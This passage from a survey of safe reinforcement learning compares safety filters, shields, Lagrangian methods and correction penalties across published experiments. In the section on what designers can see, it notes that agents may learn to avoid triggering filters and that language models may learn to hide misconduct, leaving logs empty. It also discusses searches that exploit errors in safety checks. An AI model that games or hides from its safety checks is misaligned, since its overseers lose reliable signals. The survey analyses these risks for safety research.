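With SAC, replacement scored −0.15 and projection −0.20. Replacement performed best on average, as Krasowski and colleagues conclude, but projection did better with continuous PPO and masking did better with TD3. The standard deviations were as high as 0.16, similar in size to many of the gaps in the table. On the pendulum, almost every combination scored between −0.06 and −0.15, with or without a safeguard, so the methods hardly differed on that task.

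Projection had two practical problems. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, which forced the program to reuse an earlier solution or switch to a failsafe controller. Projection also moves the system to the edge of the safe set, where fewer safe actions remain at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row left the agent with very few safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the safe action set, with a margin that the agent could learn.

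The masking results are probably out of date. The version tested required the safe actions to form a box centred on the middle of the full range, so it excluded many safe actions. The ray and generator masks that Stolz and colleagues later proposed can follow the shape of the safe set more closely.

Other experiments that Krasowski and colleagues reviewed don't give a consistent ranking either. In a cruise-control task, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In another driving task, the agent reached the goal less often with masking, possibly because it had only three coarse actions. In an energy-management task, a failsafe controller worked better than random replacement. On the drone, the failsafe controller did better with continuous PPO (−0.27 against −0.39) but worse with the finite version (−0.34 against −0.13).

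### Recording the proposal or the correction

When a filter changes an action, the training data can record either the action the agent proposed or the one the machine carried out. In one case, this choice affected the reward more than the choice between replacement, projection and masking did.

PPO with a finite list of actions and random replacement scored −0.13 when trained on the actions it proposed, and the filter changed only 2% of its actions in the final tests. When it was trained on the executed actions instead, its score fell to −0.42 and the filter changed 82% of its actions. PPO assumes that its current policy chose the actions in its data, but the replacements were drawn at random. SAC, which can learn from actions chosen by another policy, scored −0.15 either way.

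Krasowski and colleagues also tried subtracting a constant penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened. This gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate during training, averaged over the five algorithms. For PPO with discrete actions and projection, the penalty raised the test score from −0.34 to −0.24 and cut the intervention rate from 46% to 2%. For continuous PPO with projection, the score barely changed.

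### The price of putting the filter inside the policy

Markgraf and colleagues tested whether a projection filter works better as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. They used a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and a building with a battery and a heat pump. In the navigation task, at least one obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best safe route passes close to an obstacle. In the building, the agent has to keep the temperature between 18 and 24°C while limiting the electricity bill.

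The researchers trained each version seven times and tested the resulting policies on ten random seeds. The table shows average returns (higher is better) for TD3, whose deterministic policies are the most exposed to action aliasing. The remedies penalize corrections, and the table shows the best result among the penalty weights tested. The last column compares the computing time of the improved built-in filter with that of an external filter.

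| Task | External filter | External, with penalty | Built-in filter | Built-in, with remedy | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 | 5.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 | 9.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | 3.6 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 | 12.5 |

Without a remedy, the built-in filter did much worse than the external filter on every task except the pendulum, because several training runs never converged. With a remedy, it matched or beat the external filter. The extra computing time comes from calculating how the safe action changes with the proposed action. This takes longest when the projection problem is complicated, as it is for the drone and the building.

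The comparison somewhat favours the built-in filter with a remedy. Markgraf and colleagues tried two remedies with four weights each, so the table shows its best result of eight. The external filter with a penalty had four attempts, and the versions without remedies had one. The returns also varied widely. On the navigation task, the standard deviations were around 20, about three times the gap of 6.6 between the two improved versions. Even so, statistical tests showed that one of the two remedies always performed at least as well as the external filter with a penalty.

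Some results also cast doubt on the intervention rate as a measure of success. In the building task, the external filter originally made about 17 corrections per test episode. A penalty with a weight of 1 reduced this to zero, but the average return fell from −16.1 to −23.1 because the agent had learned to avoid triggering the filter in ways that made it worse at its task.

A penalty can increase the corrections it is meant to reduce. On the navigation task, A2C agents needed about 57 corrections without a penalty and 100 with a weight of 2, while their return dropped from −19.5 to −56.1. On the pendulum, however, penalising the correction of A2C's average proposal raised its score from −177 without a remedy to about −7. Markgraf and colleagues also point to drone experiments on real hardware in which penalties proportional to the correction worked better than constant penalties or none.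 The right weight seems to depend on how closely safe behaviour and good performance coincide.

### Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium

OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, in 2019. Its successor, Safety Gymnasium, appeared in 2023 with more tasks and a more realistic simulation. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons, push an object or drive in circles while avoiding certain objects and areas. In the velocity tasks, simulated animals and walking machines have to move forward as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit.

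Each environment reports a reward and a separate cost. Researchers usually treat the tasks as CMDPs, so a method that performs well on them may still produce many violations.

Spoor and colleagues used eight of these tasks to study how much Lagrangian methods depend on the multiplier. For each task, they trained PPO agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten seeds each. They then drew a curve of the return agents achieved at each level of cost.

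The curves had very different shapes. In the circle task, allowing more cost raised the return sharply up to a cost of about 20, but made little difference after that. In the button task, the return rose fairly steadily. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the curve was steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to 300 and steep again beyond that. The multiplier needed to meet a given limit also varied from task to task, so a value that works in one task can't be relied on in another.

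Next, Spoor and colleagues chose the fixed multiplier that seemed best for each task at each of two cost limits. They compared these multipliers with the standard automatic update and with the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues. The table shows selected results as average return, with average cost in brackets.

| Task and cost limit | Fixed multiplier | Standard update | PID controller |
|---|---|---|---|
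| Circle, 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |

Among the methods that met the limit, the standard update did best in 7 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, the PID controller in 6 and the fixed multiplier in 2. In the remaining combination, the goal task with a limit of 25, every method exceeded the limit.

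The best fixed value was a weak standard for judging automatic updates, which appeared to outperform it. The researchers picked that value from a smoothed curve, and it often missed its target. In the Ant task, for example, it kept the cost almost at zero but had a very poor average return. The stronger argument for automatic updates is that they save computing, because they adjust the multiplier within a single run, whereas finding the fixed values took 250 training runs per task.

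None of the three methods reliably met the limit. Of the 48 average costs that Spoor and colleagues report, 18 exceeded it: 7 with the fixed multiplier, 7 with the PID controller and 4 with the standard update. The standard update never exceeded the limit by more than about 11%. With the PID controller, the cost in the goal task was 27.5 when the limit was 10, not much lower than when the limit was 25. This may be due more to the tuning than to the method, because they tested only one set of PID constants and set the derivative term to zero.

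The average cost can also be below the limit even when many runs exceed it. For Hopper with a limit of 25, the standard update had an average cost of 24.5 and a standard deviation of 6.2 across runs. If the costs were normally distributed, a designer who trained a single policy would have about a 47% chance of getting one that exceeds the limit. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

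They also recommend testing every method at several limits. In the goal task, raising the limit from 10 to 25 increased the return under the standard update from 6.6 to 22.8. A study that used only one of these limits could easily reach a different conclusion about which method is best.

### Two filters against constrained training

Oh and colleagues compared filters with constrained training in Safety Gymnasium. A simulated car had to either reach a goal without touching four fixed pillars or crossing a wall, or drive fast around a circle without crossing a wall. Any violation ended the episode.

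The researchers first trained a fallback policy to keep the car safe, together with a neural network that estimates the safety value of each state. They then built two filters that used the same fallback:

- The value-based filter asks the network whether the situation is safe, and uses the fallback if it isn't.
- The rollout-based filter is a predictive filter that simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback, with a standstill as the safe end state.

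Oh and colleagues trained a SAC agent with each filter and, for comparison, a SAC agent without a filter and a CPO agent. They ran each version with five seeds and compared them after 100,000 steps in the goal task and 150,000 in the circle task.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some because the network's estimates contained errors, but it had fewer than either agent without a filter. CPO had the most violations in the goal task, and unfiltered SAC had the most in the circle task. Oh and colleagues plot the totals as curves and do not list exact counts.

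Both filters used the same fallback and learning algorithm, so the difference between them comes from the safety check. A learned fallback does not have to be perfect if the filter simulates what it will do before relying on it, but the network's estimate is not tested this way.

Ten runs without a violation are limited evidence of safety because, at 95% confidence, they are compatible with violations in as many as about one run in four. The general guarantee for predictive filters is a better reason to trust the rollout-based filter. That guarantee requires an accurate model, which is easy to provide here because the car is simulated.

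The filters did not reduce the return in these tests. In the goal task, both filtered agents did about as well as unfiltered SAC. In the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster than the others and ended with a clearly higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because the circle task rewards high speed close to the wall. An unfiltered agent often crashes and loses the rest of the episode, whereas a filtered agent can continue and collect useful experience. In the goal task, the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter had less unsafe exploration to prevent.

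CPO performed poorly when trained for the same number of steps as the other methods. When Oh and colleagues trained it to convergence, its return matched that of the other methods in the goal task. In the circle task, its return matched that of unfiltered SAC and the value-based filter but remained below that of the rollout-based filter.

### Unequal starting points

Some of CPO's disadvantage is unrelated to safety. The other agents used SAC, which can reuse old experience, while CPO collects new data for every update, so a comparison after 100,000 steps favours SAC. Spoor and colleagues gave each of their PPO agents, which also rely on fresh data, 35 million steps. CPO's policy network was smaller too, with 64 neurons per layer instead of 256. A Lagrangian version of SAC would have been a fairer comparison for the filters, since only the treatment of safety would have differed.

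The comparison also favored the filters. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback for two million steps, 20 times as many as the agents spent on the goal task, and counted violations only after that. They also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the ones with the highest return and the fewest violations. For CPO, they used the benchmark's standard implementation as released.

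Whether the head start is unfair depends on what the designer has available. If a good simulator exists, it makes sense to use it to build a filter before the real machine starts learning, because crashes in the simulator do no damage. But a Lagrangian agent could also practise in that simulator, where its early crashes would be equally harmless. A fair test would give both methods the same two million steps, then move them to a slightly different environment and count violations only there. Without a simulator or another model, the Lagrangian agent may be the only option.

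Shields often have an even bigger advantage because they start with the environment's actual rules, including the probabilities, whereas an unshielded agent has to discover them by trial and error. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that adds shields to standard training programs. The paper also introduces MiniGridSafe, which extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, with random events and additional moving agents. For these new tasks, the software automatically translates the environment's definition into the model that the shield needs.

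This makes shields much easier to study, but it removes the hardest step in applying them. Pranger and Könighofer note that writing such a model by hand can take a lot of effort and expertise in specialised modelling languages. The designer also has to write a function that maps each observation to a model state. Results from MiniGridSafe can show how a shield behaves when the model is right, but they don't measure how often designers will get the model right.

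The table summarises what the safeguards received in each study and what each study treated as unsafe.

| Study | Information supplied in advance | What counted as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues | Equations of motion, bounds on disturbances and a verified safe set | Leaving the safe states |
| Markgraf and colleagues | Equations of motion and bounds on disturbances | Breaking limits on the state or hitting an obstacle |
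| Spoor and colleagues | None, only a cost signal during training | An average cost above the limit |
| Oh and colleagues | A pre-trained fallback and, for one filter, a simulator | Crossing a wall or touching a pillar |
| Pranger and Könighofer | A complete model of the environment | A risk of reaching an unsafe state above a chosen threshold |

None of these studies compares a filter with a Lagrangian method while using the same learning algorithm, information and tuning for both. They provide good evidence about choices within each family, such as how a filter should check actions or how to update a multiplier, but much weaker evidence about which family is better.

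### One word for different kinds of harm

The last column of the table also shows why violation counts from different studies can't be compared directly. In Oh and colleagues' tasks, the first contact with a pillar ends the episode, so each episode has at most one violation. Under a cost budget, the episode continues and the costs add up. If every contact costs 1, an agent with a limit of 25 may touch obstacles an average of 25 times per episode and still count as safe.

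This also affects the comparison with CPO. If CPO's budget is above zero, counting every violation measures how well it avoids all violations, which it was not designed to do. Conversely, a filter that never allows a violation may score poorly on a benchmark that rewards agents for using their whole budget.

Even methods called "shielded" can follow different safety standards. In an example from Pranger and Könighofer, the shield allows an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within the next 15 steps is at most 5%, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. An agent that makes ten separate choices, each with an immediate 5% risk, has about a 40% chance of reaching an unsafe state. Such a shield can therefore work as intended and still allow violations, unlike a classical shield with a correct model.

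Violations also differ in how much harm they do. A room at 17.9°C and a drone outside its safe region both break a hard constraint, but most people would worry much more about the drone. A benchmark that adds up violations treats all those within a task as equal unless its designers weight them differently. For a machine that could injure someone, it would be more useful to know how many episodes contained a serious failure, how severe each failure was, and whether it happened in a simulator or in the real world.

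## What agents and designers learn about dangerous options

A safeguard that prevents every violation during training may leave the agent unable to behave safely without it. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that designers may discard a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. That works only if the policy itself avoids unsafe actions. An optimal policy may not, because when a shield filters the agent's actions, proposing an unsafe action can earn as much reward as proposing a safe one. Researchers test what an agent has learned by training it with a safeguard, then counting its failures with the safeguard switched off.

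### Snake with and without a shield

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) used a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. Before each crossing, the shield calculates the lowest achievable risk of a collision in the near future for every corridor the snake could take, and blocks those whose risk exceeds a threshold.

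In the hardest experiment, a win earned 100 points and an apple only 10, which encouraged the agent to take risks to cut off its opponent. Könighofer and colleagues trained one agent without a shield and one with a shield that blocked any action with a risk above 1%. Two more agents had "informed" shields, which also subtracted 100 points for every action they blocked. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

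| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four policies did about equally well. They lost only when the other snake finished its apples first, never through a collision. A designer who tested them only with the shield would have missed how differently they behaved without it.

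Könighofer and colleagues attribute the result to the feedback each agent received. An unshielded agent crashes, loses points and learns to avoid the action that caused the crash. A shielded agent never gets a bad result from a blocked action, so that action may look like a good alternative. The informed shields restore some of this feedback, but they penalise actions that might lead to a collision later, rather than the action that directly causes one. Könighofer and colleagues suspect this delay makes the safety rule harder to learn.

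The fixed size of the penalty may also mislead the agent. A corridor with a 2% risk of turning a win into a loss lowers the expected score by about 4 points, because a win scores +100 and a loss −100. The strict informed shield subtracts 100 points for that corridor, the same as for one that leads to certain death. The agent learns to avoid both corridors but not which is worse, and it needs that information when every corridor carries some risk.

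A second agent received no reward for cutting off its opponent and played more cautiously. For this agent, the strict informed shield clearly reduced collisions after the shield was removed, but the 50% version did not. Training without a shield again produced the fewest collisions. The published win counts do not show how much results vary between training runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

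### When removal does less damage

Agents trained with a shield sometimes keep much of what they learned after losing it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) used six small grid worlds in which the agent can't observe everything. In one, the agent has a limited field of view and must evade a faster robot. Some agents trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then lost it, either at once or gradually. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield operates falls from 1 to 0, so the agent experiences the results of a few forbidden actions while the shield still blocks most of them.

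The table shows the average number of violations across the six tasks, with at most one per episode. Training lasted 5,000 episodes.

| Treatment | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |

Even when the shield was suddenly removed, agents committed about half as many violations as those trained without one. In Snake, however, the shielded agents did worse than the unshielded one. This is probably because the tasks differed in how well an agent could learn without a shield. The unshielded Snake agent won 87% of its games. In Carr and colleagues' tasks, rewards were so rare that unshielded agents often learned little. In a maze of hidden traps, for example, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield,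 it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it had successes to learn from.

Experiencing harm doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to avoid it. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tasks, an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into lava throughout training. In another, an unshielded agent never learned to escape an opponent.

The low figures for gradual removal are averages over quite different tasks. In the evasion task, the shield often had nothing to block, and the actions it did block rarely led to a collision, so removing it is a much weaker test than removing a shield that intervenes often.

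Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to find out when agents become dependent on a filter (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*). The agents balanced a pendulum or docked a simulated spacecraft, which had to arrive at less than 0.2 m/s. The researchers trained each version with ten random seeds and tested each policy 100 times, with and without the filter.

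Agents trained with a safety filter sometimes became dependent on it. With PPO and a filter that switches to a backup controller, every pendulum policy succeeded both with the filter and without it. In two-dimensional docking, success fell from 92% with the filter to 34% without it. A small penalty for each intervention changed these figures to 73% and 46%. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with the penalty succeeded in 89% of tests with the filter and 92% without it. Even within one training configuration, dependence formed with some random seeds and not with others, so one policy's success without the filter is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

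Agents that trained without a filter and were penalized for actual violations produced the most consistent policies when tested without a filter. When training itself must be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent when the filter intervenes. They also found that agents depended less on filters that switch to a backup controller at the last moment than on filters that make small corrections earlier. They attribute this to the agent being able to explore more varied situations before the filter intervenes.

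### How much a correction penalty teaches

A penalty can be more informative if it depends on the size of the correction. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so the drone could not follow it exactly without breaking the rules. They multiplied the squared correction by a weight and subtracted the result from the reward. The table gives the average return, out of a possible 250.

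| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

At the two lower weights, the policies were almost useless without the filter. At a weight of 10, removing the filter did not change the average return, although results without it varied widely between runs and starting points. Every group of policies broke the constraints without the filter, though higher weights led to fewer violations. An unchanged return therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned to be safe.

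A weight of 1 gave the highest return with the filter on, but was among the worst weights once the filter was removed, so designers need to decide before training whether the filter will remain. Wu and colleagues consider it critical to their method to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the agent learns to work with it. For drones trained without a filter, adding one only at deployment lowered the return from 222 to 200.

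In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the filter and the penalty. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
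| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A robot trained with only a filter did worse without it than a robot trained with no safeguard. Adding the penalty removed most of this dependence on the filter. Training with the penalty alone worked almost as well, so most of the safe behaviour that remained without the filter came from the penalty. The filter's clearest benefit was preventing collisions during training. It may also have made the policy more robust. In tests without a filter and with random disturbances in the robot's motion, the combined method succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone.

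*Learning When to Act* (2026) studies controllers that also choose how long to wait before their next update. Disabling both the safety override and its penalty shortened the average wait on the pendulum from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds. The safeguard evidently helped the controller wait longer, but because both parts were disabled together, this ablation doesn't show whether the override or the penalty was responsible.

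### Situations missing from the training data

With either kind of penalty, the agent still doesn't learn how to act in situations it never reaches. A working filter stops the car from ever being 5 m from the wall at 6 m/s. Once the filter is removed, one mistake can put the car there, and the agent won't have learned what to do next.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) treats this as a separate problem from the feedback that the filter hides. In its hardest training task, three simulated robots crossed paths among four obstacles. When policies trained with SAC behind a filter were tested without it, they reached every goal, but 98.3% of the episodes included a collision.

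The first problem is that SAC can overvalue unsafe proposals, because it is trained only on the good results of the corrected actions. Gadipudi and colleagues replaced SAC with a method that learns only from the actions the robots carried out. This reduced the share of episodes with a collision to 8.0%.

They then filled the gap in the data with artificial states in which robots were moving towards nearby obstacles, walls or other robots. They calculated the filter's response in each state and trained the policy to imitate it. No robot had to enter these states, even in simulation. With this added data, the policies caused no collisions in the hardest task, or in 1,800 test episodes across six settings with one or three robots that sensed only their surroundings.

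The same policies controlled teams of 16 robots without further training. The robots collided in 7.0% of episodes, compared with 100% for policies that had not learned from artificial states. What the policies learned from the filter therefore carried over to new situations, but imperfectly.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove how much error such a policy can tolerate. The filter requires the barrier value h to fall no faster than αh. If the policy sets each robot's velocity directly, the robots start in the safe set, and h never falls faster than αh + ν, then h never drops below −ν/α. For example, if α is 1 per second and the filter keeps a margin of 0.1 m around each obstacle, the robots avoid contact as long as ν is below 0.1 m/s. Small errors don't add up over time, because the condition becomes stricter as the margin shrinks. But designers measure the error only in the states they sample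 for training, so the guarantee holds only if those states cover the ones the robots will meet.

Gadipudi and colleagues also tested *CBF-RL*'s combination of filter and penalty, adapted for several robots. It matched their own method in some single-robot tests, but in the hardest task, collisions occurred in 44% of episodes and only 11% of robots reached their goals. They suggest that the penalty discourages robots from approaching anything, even though every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something. These results don't contradict the original ones, because they adapted the method and used a different learning algorithm.

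### What the designers can see

A filter's log of corrections can serve as an early warning. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that a correction reveals an unsafe proposal before any violation occurs, and that its size indicates how unsafe the proposal was. Hamilton and colleagues describe a filter that also uses its internal simulation to estimate what the rejected action would have led to, so the agent can learn from the predicted failure without causing it. They left this design for future work.

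The log contains only the proposals that the filter classifies as dangerous. If the filter's model omits ice, for instance, a proposal that would make the car skid is not logged. An overcautious filter records harmless proposals as dangerous.

Penalties also make the log harder to interpret. The log may be empty because the agent has learned what is dangerous or because, as in Markgraf and colleagues' building task, it avoids triggering the filter even when this makes it worse at its job. With language models, the log may also be empty because the model has learned to hide its misconduct.

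Lagrangian training and training with a fixed penalty for each violation both produce a record of real violations. In the drone experiment, agents trained without a filter, with either a fixed penalty or none, broke a constraint in 67% to 83% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% for agents trained with the filter. In return, designers see actual consequences, such as the speed at which a car hits the wall. They may also discover a kind of accident that no model predicted, if the cost signal registers it.

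Designers can't tell from a mask alone whether the agent would have chosen the forbidden actions. They could check the scores that the policy network gives those actions before the program applies the mask, but a high score may be left over from the network's random starting weights. As Huang and Ontañón's example showed, learning from allowed actions doesn't directly update the scores of forbidden ones. An informed shield makes the scores more meaningful because it also trains the agent on the blocked actions.

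The safeguard can also learn about danger while the policy learns nothing about it. *FAITH* (2026) trains a safety critic and a filter alongside a task policy whose reward contains no safety term. As the policy improves, it visits fewer dangerous states and the critic could forget them, so the method stores old unsafe and near-boundary experiences and keeps training the critic on them. Designers can consult the critic, but they have little reason to expect the policy to behave safely on its own.

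### Shields learned from accidents

If designers don't know the dangers in advance, a shield can learn them from experience. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022), the shield keeps a table of every state and action that has led to a catastrophe, and the agent may never choose that action in that state again. Agents can share the table, so a whole fleet of cars can learn from one car's accident. In a simple test environment, the method had fewer catastrophic actions and higher returns than ordinary PPO and several safe-learning methods. The advantage was largest when agents shared their experience or learned several tasks in the same environment.

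Each catastrophe still has to happen once before the table can forbid it. The table also covers only exact matches. An entry that forbids accelerating at 2 m/s² when the car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s doesn't cover the same action at 9.9 m. A neural network could generalise from the recorded cases, but it might also block safe actions or allow a recorded mistake to be repeated. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining a table for known catastrophes with a network for similar situations.

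Identifying the action that caused an accident is often harder than storing it. Once the car has accelerated at 2 m/s² from 10 m away, it can no longer avoid the impact, and full braking is the least harmful choice left. A shield that forbids the last action before an impact would rule out that braking. Shperberg and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the agent receives a correct label for each catastrophic action. To get such labels in practice, they suggest tracing accidents backwards in a simulator or asking experts to investigate them, as happens after aviation accidents.

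In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume the designer starts with more information, knowing which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. While the agent explores, the program counts the outcomes, estimates an interval for each probability and updates the shield.

The designer has to choose how the shield treats uncertainty. Suppose the limit on risk is 20% and the data so far put an action's risk between 10% and 30%. A robust shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes 10% and allows it. The robust shield may never improve, because blocking the action stops the agent from collecting data that could show the action is acceptable.

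Either way, getting this information takes many failures. A standard 95% interval after n attempts extends about √(ln 40 / 2n) on either side of the observed failure rate. If an action fails 15% of the time, the agent needs about 740 attempts before the top of the interval drops to 20%, and about 110 of them will fail. If the action fails 30% of the time, an optimistic shield allows about 185 attempts and 55 failures before it blocks the action. That many failures may be acceptable in a simulator or when the harm is minor, but designers need other evidence when the failures are car crashes.

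### Whether a search should produce dangerous plans

In *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argues that designers should not build a system that searches for ways to harm them and then depend on something else, such as a filter, to stop it. Extra safeguards can still be useful as a second line of defence. But if the system is looking for a way around them, the designers have already made a mistake, even if they expect the search to fail.

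A strong search can turn rare errors in the check into likely failures. Suppose a planner finds 10 harmful plans that score higher than its best safe plan, and the check has an independent 1% chance of missing each one. If the planner submits them all, the check has about a 90% chance of stopping all of them. If a stronger search finds 1,000 such plans, the same check has only about a 0.004% chance of stopping them all.

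Moving the same check into the search doesn't solve this problem. If a mask wrongly allows a harmful action, an agent that benefits from the action will tend to find it. Yudkowsky's principle is therefore more about the goal of the search than about when the check happens. Experiments that remove the filter are a modest test of this. The Snake agent trained behind a shield followed the rules only while the shield was on, whereas Gadipudi and colleagues' policies usually avoided collisions without the filter.

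The argument for letting the agent propose anything is that blocked proposals show designers where the reward conflicts with safety before anyone gets hurt. Designers can turn each one into a test for the next version. A system that never proposes anything dangerous gives no such warning, even if it would behave badly under slightly different conditions.

But designers can obtain many of these test cases without an agent that pursues harmful plans. König and colleagues used a verifier to find states that led to failure and retrained the policy from those states, while Gadipudi and colleagues constructed near-collisions themselves. A separate test program can search for failures in a simulator, where they cause no damage.

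Blocked proposals also become somewhat less useful as warnings once designers train the agent on them. Suppose an agent has 100 harmful habits and the filter detects 99. Training the agent until the filter blocks nothing may remove those 99 and leave the one it misses. The log would then show no blocked proposals, so designers need a check that wasn't used in training to find the remaining habit.

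Proposals also differ in how dangerous they are before the system acts on them. A proposed acceleration does nothing until the car carries it out, so a log of rejected accelerations is harmless. But some plans contain dangerous information, and a filter that blocks the system from acting on them doesn't remove the hazard if someone can read the log.

Fabio Urbina and colleagues demonstrated a related risk in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their company's drug-discovery software used a learned model of toxicity to avoid harmful molecules. For a conference on the misuse of science, they made the search favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the program listed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, so the result doesn't show that the new molecules would be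 as toxic as predicted.

The same model of harm that had kept the search safe also made the harmful search possible. In Lagrangian notation, the search changed from maximising J − λC to maximising J + λC. A safety critic that ranks actions can guide a harmful search in the same way. A filter that only labels candidates "safe" or "unsafe" gives less guidance, but someone who can query it freely can still use it to sort them. When knowing the harmful options is itself dangerous, designers therefore have to restrict access to the safety model and its logs as carefully as access to the system the model protects.

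## Tests against opponents and errors in the safety check

An agent that behaves safely in ordinary tests may still fail when an opponent searches the finished policy for weaknesses. The agent's own training can also act as such a search, because it may reward the agent for reaching states that the safety check wrongly accepts.

### A touchdown game between robots

Wu and colleagues studied opponents in their touchdown game, which two four-legged robots play on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. If the robots collide, the one that was approaching faster is at fault and loses.

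The method trains a safety filter first. A fallback policy learns to keep the robot safe while an adversary learns to make it fail, and a critic learns to rate the safety of each action. The task policy then learns with this filter active. If the critic rejects a proposed action, the filter searches for the closest action that the critic accepts and uses the fallback if it finds none.

Wu and colleagues compared this with four ways of training without a filter: ending the episode at each violation, subtracting a fixed penalty, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. They also tested each of the four with the filter added at deployment, for nine set-ups in all. Each set-up had five training seeds and played 31,200 games in a round-robin tournament. The table gives the percentages of games won and of games without a safety violation.

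| Training | Wins, no filter | Safe, no filter | Wins, with filter | Safe, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | Not tested | Not tested | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Ending the episode | 56.0 | 84.2 | 51.3 | 87.6 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 | 75.9 | 53.5 | 89.2 |
| CPO | 37.6 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 84.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2 | 69.1 | 44.6 | 91.5 |

Adding the filter only at deployment raised safe rates by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the filter frequently correcting these policies, because they had never learned to work with it.

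For each policy, the researchers also identified the opponent with the highest net win rate against it (wins minus losses, as a share of all games). This rate averaged 0.11 against the policies trained with the filter and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the others. If no games were drawn, the strongest opponent won about 56% of its games at a rate of 0.11 and about 88% at 0.75. The pool included reckless opponents without a filter but none trained to beat the finished policies, so these figures are lower bounds on the net win rate that the best possible opponent could achieve.

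In a second game, one robot attacks and the other defends. Training with the filter in place again gave the best results, with a win rate of 77.5% and a safe rate of 87.9%. PPO-Lagrangian won 63.0% of its games and was safe in 67.6%, while CPO won 22.3% and was safe in 46.9%. In this game, adding the filter only after training sharply lowered the win rates of some policies, from 63.0% to 49.5% for PPO-Lagrangian and from 68.1% to 46.0% for the policies trained by ending the episode.

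Wu and colleagues then had real robots play this second game against a person, with ten trials in each role.

| Training | Touchdowns as attacker | Safe as attacker | Successful defences | Safe as defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Ending the episode | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

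With only ten trials each, the difference between seven successes and five could easily be chance, although the gap to CPO is unlikely to be. CPO's perfect safety record as a defender is misleading, because the robot wandered across the field without challenging the attacker. The person also played differently against each robot. When the person defended, their peak speed averaged 2.14 m/s against the policy trained behind the filter and 0.74 m/s against PPO-Lagrangian. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that their robot faced the harder test.

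### An opponent who also plays safe

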